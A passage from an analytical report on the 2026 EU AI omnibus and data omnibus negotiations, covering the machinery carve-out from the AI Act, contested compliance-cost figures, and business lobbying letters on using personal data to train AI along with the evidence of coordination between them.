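The hardest question in the trilogue was which product laws to move out of Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. According to techUK's *EU AI Omnibus deal reached*, it caused the talks to collapse on 28 April. The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May that moved only machinery. The final regulation gives possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery law as the reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission had proposed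 moving them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) called the outcome a "major win" for manufacturers but a "missed opportunity" for medical technology.

### The cost figures

The March signatories wrote that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000 and annual costs of up to €150,000 after that. They put the initial cost at €600,000 when certification and staff are included.

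A footnote gives the sources. The €319,000 comes from the Commission's original impact assessment of the AI Act. DigitalEurope probably based its November 2023 figure of "well over €300,000" on the same assessment. The €600,000 comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association (a trade body) and the General Catalyst Institute (which belongs to a venture capital firm). The €600,000 includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for external certification, and 10–20% of managers' time.

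Niestadt cites a very different figure from the same impact assessment, a maximum of €10,000 for companies, but adds that the Commission now thinks several of its estimates were too low. The two figures probably cover different costs. A firm without a quality-management system must build one, which costs far more than documenting a single product.

DigitalEurope used the higher figure again in May, when it said the machinery deal would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. Its source does not support this, because the €600,000 was an estimate of the whole initial cost of complying with the AI Act, not just the part that duplicates machinery law. Some AI requirements will also still apply to machine-makers through machinery law.

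### Labelling, registration and small firms

From 2 August 2026 the Act required providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it. The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to comply. CCIA Europe, DigitalEurope, BDI and the April signatories all asked for twelve. They also wanted the extension to cover deployers, the companies that use such systems and must label deepfakes. All but DigitalEurope explicitly asked for it to cover new systems too.

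The groups got less extra time than the Commission had offered. The Council supported six months and the Parliament's committees three. The final law gives four, until 2 December 2026, and only for the marking duty on existing systems. The groups' complaint about timing still had some basis. According to CMS, the Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June and its guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the rules took effect.

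The Commission also wanted to abolish the duty to register Annex III systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. BDI, DigitalEurope and B9+ agreed that the duty was a burden with little benefit. Consumer groups, civil society organisations and the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep it, since a company could otherwise exempt itself without anyone outside knowing. The European Economic and Social Committee also thought that such decisions should not remain purely internal, even though the rapporteur for its opinion on the omnibus was an employers' representative (Willems, in *Digital Omnibus*).

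The Council and the Parliament both restored registration in a simpler form. Companies no longer have to publish their reasons for claiming the exemption, but they must still write them down and show them to regulators on request.

The Commission also proposed to extend the Act's concessions for small and medium-sized firms, such as simpler documentation and lower fines, to slightly larger companies called "small mid-caps". BDI welcomed this and wanted simpler documentation for high-risk systems in general. CCIA Europe asked for the concessions to cover every company, arguing that a system's risk depends on its nature and use, not its provider's size. This argument is consistent with the Act's risk-based approach, but the change would have removed an advantage that small firms have over CCIA Europe's own members, which include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

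Lawmakers extended the concessions to small mid-caps but no further. The Commission estimated that this extension would save €2.5 million a year, out of up to €429.5 million for the whole proposal. Small firms had mostly asked the Commission for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

### AI at work

In its July 2025 paper, BusinessEurope complained that three laws cover the same AI software for allocating tasks to workers: the AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through apps. It asked for a single risk assessment that would satisfy all three. It also wanted to narrow the directive's prohibitions and end platforms' duty to share their data protection assessments with workers.

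CCIA Europe had a more limited request, to align the definition of automated systems in the AI Act and the directive with the GDPR.

The AI omnibus did not change the Platform Work Directive. It also kept recruitment and other employment uses in Annex III, so its main effect on workers is to delay the safeguards for these uses by 16 months.

### The critics and industry's reply

Shortly before the Commission published its proposal, trade unions and civil society organisations called on it in a public letter to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws. When the proposal came out, Agustín Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called it deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Euronews (2025) reported. BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, defended the proposal the same day, saying it met long-standing demands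 from European business owners and was "about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure".

Both sides also appealed to legal certainty. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argued that reopening the Act would create more uncertainty and undermine the work of businesses that had already prepared. DigitalEurope argued against keeping the old deadline because compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and functioning authorities. DigitalEurope is more convincing on the delay, since the Commission and most governments also accepted that the tools were missing. But missing standards do not explain why companies should stop registering the systems they exempt, or why the fundamental-rights assessment should be dropped, as BDI again demanded. The final law keeps both requirements.

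The critics had a stronger complaint about procedure. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical, although it expected them to save hundreds of millions of euros a year.

Reyna's charge about Big Tech fits the final law less well than it fitted the proposal. Machine makers won the largest structural change, while providers of generative AI got a shorter grace period than the Commission had offered and no significant relief from the rules on general-purpose models. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. CCIA Europe and the other April signatories had supported these bans. Big technology companies benefit from the later dates for high-risk systems, but so does every other company that sells or uses such systems. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus*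 (2026) reported that businesses unanimously welcomed the longer deadlines, while industry associations still wanted more changes for industrial AI.

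## How closely did the groups coordinate on the use of personal data for AI?

The Commission proposed the data omnibus on the same day as the AI omnibus. Part of it concerns when a company may train AI on personal data, which is mainly a matter of privacy law. Business groups published four letters about the proposal between 26 May and 11 June 2026. BusinessEurope's member federations openly relied on its letter in theirs. The evidence that BusinessEurope also coordinated with the digital trade groups is much weaker.

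### The legal question

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without asking people first if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and people's rights and interests do not outweigh that purpose. People can still object. AI developers can hardly ask everyone whose words appear in their training data, so many already rely on legitimate interest, although KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that this has been legally disputed.

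If the data are not personal, the company needs no legal ground to use them. The difficult case is pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. The EU's Court of Justice considered an example in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, but kept the key. The Court accepted that such data can be personal for whoever holds the key but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone.

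The Commission wanted to add both points to the GDPR. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes the proposed wording. Under a new Article 88c, companies could treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. A longer definition of personal data would exclude information that a given organisation cannot link to a person, even if a later recipient could.

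Member states' governments removed both changes from the Council's drafts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the new definition. The second draft, of 15 April, also rejected Article 88c. Agence Europe (2026) reported that this went further than the EU's data protection authorities, which had been willing to accept the article with safeguards.

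Cyprus, which held the Council presidency until the end of June, explained the deletions in a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). It argued that a definition tied to each company's abilities would fragment the law. It also argued that Article 88c would mostly repeat existing duties and would single out one legal ground when the GDPR treats them all equally. Cyprus kept a recital stating that AI development may count as a legitimate interest. The dispute over training was therefore more about how firmly to state this in the law than about whether companies could use this ground.

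### The four letters

The first letter, the industry associations' *Joint Industry Statement*, has the date 26 May in its file name. It was addressed to member states and EU policymakers, and its 22 signatories included CCIA Europe, BSA, ITI, DOT Europe, MedTech Europe, and advertising and online retail associations. They wanted to keep the Commission's changes to the GDPR, including the definition and "more workable conditions" for using personal data in AI. But their most detailed demands were about cookies. The Commission had proposed letting people set their cookie choices once, for example in a browser, and making websites respect them. The signatories called this unfeasible, and also wanted to let companies place cookies on any of the GDPR's legal grounds, not only consent.

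The next day BusinessEurope published an open letter, *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity* (2026). Beyrer, BusinessEurope's director general, was the only signatory and addressed it to the EU institutions, national governments and "the broader EU policy community". He mainly wanted the new definition of personal data. Unless lawmakers wrote the Court's approach into the GDPR, he argued, a small firm would have to work through the case law to find out whether the GDPR applied.

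Beyrer also accused the Council of inconsistency. He wrote that it had removed the definition and the AI clause on the grounds that they had no impact assessment, yet kept the central cookie mechanism, which had none either. Cyprus later gave other reasons for dropping the AI clause. Two weeks after the letter, it also deleted the cookie mechanism, partly because of the missing assessment. This removed the inconsistency but did not help BusinessEurope on the definition.

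On 3 June fourteen national federations from thirteen countries, all members of BusinessEurope, wrote to the members of the Council. They included BDI, MEDEF, Confindustria, Ibec and Lewiatan. BDI may have organised the letter, since it is listed first and the list is not alphabetical. The federations' one specific request was that governments not conclude the negotiations "prematurely". They argued that time pressure had left unresolved legal questions in the Data Act and the AI Act, and that the Parliament would not have a position before early 2027 anyway. They did not mention AI training or the definition of personal data. A footnote refers readers to BusinessEurope's letter for detail.

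DigitalEurope and 30 other associations wrote to member states' representatives on 11 June (DIGITALEUROPE, *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification*, 2026). Most were national technology associations, but European federations of medicine, lighting and home appliance manufacturers also signed. The signatories too asked for more time. They put the Data Act first, asking for voluntary data sharing to replace its duty to hand over data. They also asked for clearer legal grounds for using data in AI and a single point for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

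DigitalEurope's letter relies heavily on cost figures. It puts the cost of the Data Act at €235 million a year plus €410 million in one-off costs for manufacturers, based on a Commission estimate. It puts the cost of two cybersecurity laws at €60.2 billion or more, but gives no source. These figures cover whole laws, so they do not show how much the omnibus could save. The letter also cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness to put GDPR compliance costs at "over €10 million" per large organisation. BusinessEurope had cited the same report but wrote that the costs "may reach" €10 million.

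| Demand | Technology groups, 26 May | BusinessEurope, 27 May | Federations, 3 June | DigitalEurope, 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New definition of personal data | Yes | Main demand | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Clearer rules on data for AI | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Looser cookie rules | Most detailed demand | Mentioned only as a comparison | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
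| Data Act | Protect trade secrets | Make data easier to reuse | Cited as a rushed law | Voluntary sharing |
| One EU point for cyber reports | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| More negotiating time | Yes | Not mentioned | Main demand | Yes |

Eurochambres and SMEunited signed none of the four.

The groups' aims on the Data Act may conflict. Beyrer worried that data obtained under the Act would stay "locked in silos" and hold back European AI, while DigitalEurope worried that manufacturers would have to give data to competitors.

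### How strong is the evidence of coordination?

The clearest evidence of coordination is the footnote, which shows that the federations had read BusinessEurope's letter and were content to let BusinessEurope represent them on the details. The letter is also on MEDEF's website. But a confederation and its members are supposed to work together, so this does not point to a wider alliance. BusinessEurope and the federations neither cited the technology groups or DigitalEurope nor were cited by them.

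The timing is weaker evidence of coordination, because the Council's calendar explains it. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), Cyprus circulated its third draft on 21 May and officials discussed it on the 27th, the day of BusinessEurope's letter. The federations wrote five days before the governments' ambassadors discussed the file on 8 June, and DigitalEurope wrote four days before the officials met again. Cyprus wanted a negotiating mandate by the end of the month, according to Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, so any group that wanted changes had to write in those weeks.

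AFNUM, MedTech Europe and Technology Ireland signed both the technology groups' letter and DigitalEurope's, and Finland's EK signed both the federations' letter and DigitalEurope's. Technology Ireland is part of Ibec, so one Irish organisation was involved in three of the four letters. There is no record that these members passed drafts from one group to another, though they could have. EK's involvement might explain why the federations and DigitalEurope both argued that the Parliament's timetable left no reason to hurry, but the argument is obvious enough that they could have made it independently.

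A fifth letter provides an example of stronger evidence of coordination. On 24 June fifteen start-up, retail and digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom, published *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (European tech associations, 2026). They ended by saying they were "ready to engage constructively in support of a meaningful and workable result", exactly the words the technology groups had used on 26 May. Two associations, FEDMA and Danish Entrepreneurs, had signed both letters, so one text was almost certainly a source for the other. The first four letters have no such sentence in common. Their closest match is a stock phrase, "at the expense of quality", which the technology groups and the federations both used in warning against speed.

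The groups also all worked from the Commission's proposal. Most of their demands amounted to restoring what the Council had removed from it, so they could have reached the same position without speaking to each other.

### Did large technology companies shape the proposal?

In January 2026, before the letters, two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compared the Commission's text with earlier lobbying papers. DigitalEurope had asked the Commission to clarify that pseudonymised data are not personal when recipients "cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". Both DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe had wanted legitimate interest confirmed as a lawful basis for AI. The two monitoring groups also reported that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

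The comparison shows that the Commission proposed much of what these groups wanted, but it is weaker evidence of why. The new definition also resembles the Court's ruling, and companies were already using legitimate interest to train AI. Some of the proposals only loosely match what the groups requested. Google had asked for an exemption from requests for personal data that took "disproportionate effort" to answer, while the Commission proposed one for requests from people who abuse the right of access. The watchdogs themselves attribute another change, on automated decisions, mainly to lobbying by insurers.

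DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied in February that large technology companies are "a small part" of its membership. Each member has one vote, and all companies pay the same fee. DIGITALEUROPE did not deny asking for the changes to the GDPR, but said they clarified existing concepts and removed no core safeguards. Its voting rules are a fair answer to the claim that a few companies control it, but they do not show who drafts its positions or who would gain most from them. CCIA declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond*.

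BusinessEurope's letter took up the same argument, though it was not a reply to the watchdogs. Beyrer objected to a "binary opposition between citizens and large corporations", because the GDPR applies to organisations of every size. His examples were a bookshop analysing its sales, a farm and a gym that tracks attendance, and he cited Draghi's figure of up to €500,000 in compliance costs for a small or medium-sized firm. This is a reasonable argument for clearer definitions, but it is less convincing on AI training, because few businesses like these train models. Max Schrems, chair of the privacy group noyb, argues in its *AI* (2026) that the AI clause mainly helps companies that have collected data on a massive scale. Yet the start-up associations that wrote on 24 June also wanted the clause, and warned that without it smaller European developers would have to use less varied data. Both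 may be right, because the clause could help small developers while helping the companies with the most data even more.

The cookie mechanism is a better test of influence on the Council, because governments removed a measure that large companies opposed. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) describes a study produced for Google, which estimated that browser-level consent would cost European businesses €40–50 billion a year in advertising revenue. The retail and start-up groups also welcomed the deletion, saying the mechanism would have given more power to a few "gatekeeper browsers", the largest of which is Google's.

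### The file in late 2026

The most common request in the letters, for more time, was the first to be met. Cyprus had put a mandate before the ambassadors for their meeting on 26 June, but it came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time to study the package. AAVIT, a Czech technology association that had signed DigitalEurope's letter, called this a "limited but tangible success for the shared campaign". Federations from six of the eight countries had signed the letter of 3 June, which is consistent with AAVIT's claim, but so had federations from seven countries whose governments were not among the eight. Germany also had its own objections and had sent Cyprus a list of late amendments on data rules.

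Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that BusinessEurope's Martynas Barysas complained in July that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. His members had asked for those talks to take longer, though they wanted them to produce a better text.

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and the Council agreed its position on 21 October. The AI clause returned as Article 88bis, although Agence Europe had run the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* in April. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, governments also chose national reporting points over a single European one. They left out the central cookie mechanism but allowed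 more cookies without consent. The technology groups therefore got part of what they wanted on cookies, and BusinessEurope got the AI clause but not the new definition of personal data, which it had put first.

Schrems called the clause "digital expropriation" and said it would let companies use personal data for AI with almost no limits. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) also criticises the clause, but describes it as still resting on the GDPR's existing ground, including the right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position as a whole.

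None of this is law yet. Rudl expected the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues cannot begin until it does. In December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise reported that the Parliament's talks had paused because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP. It said the Nordic business federations were using the time to promote seven amendments of their own.
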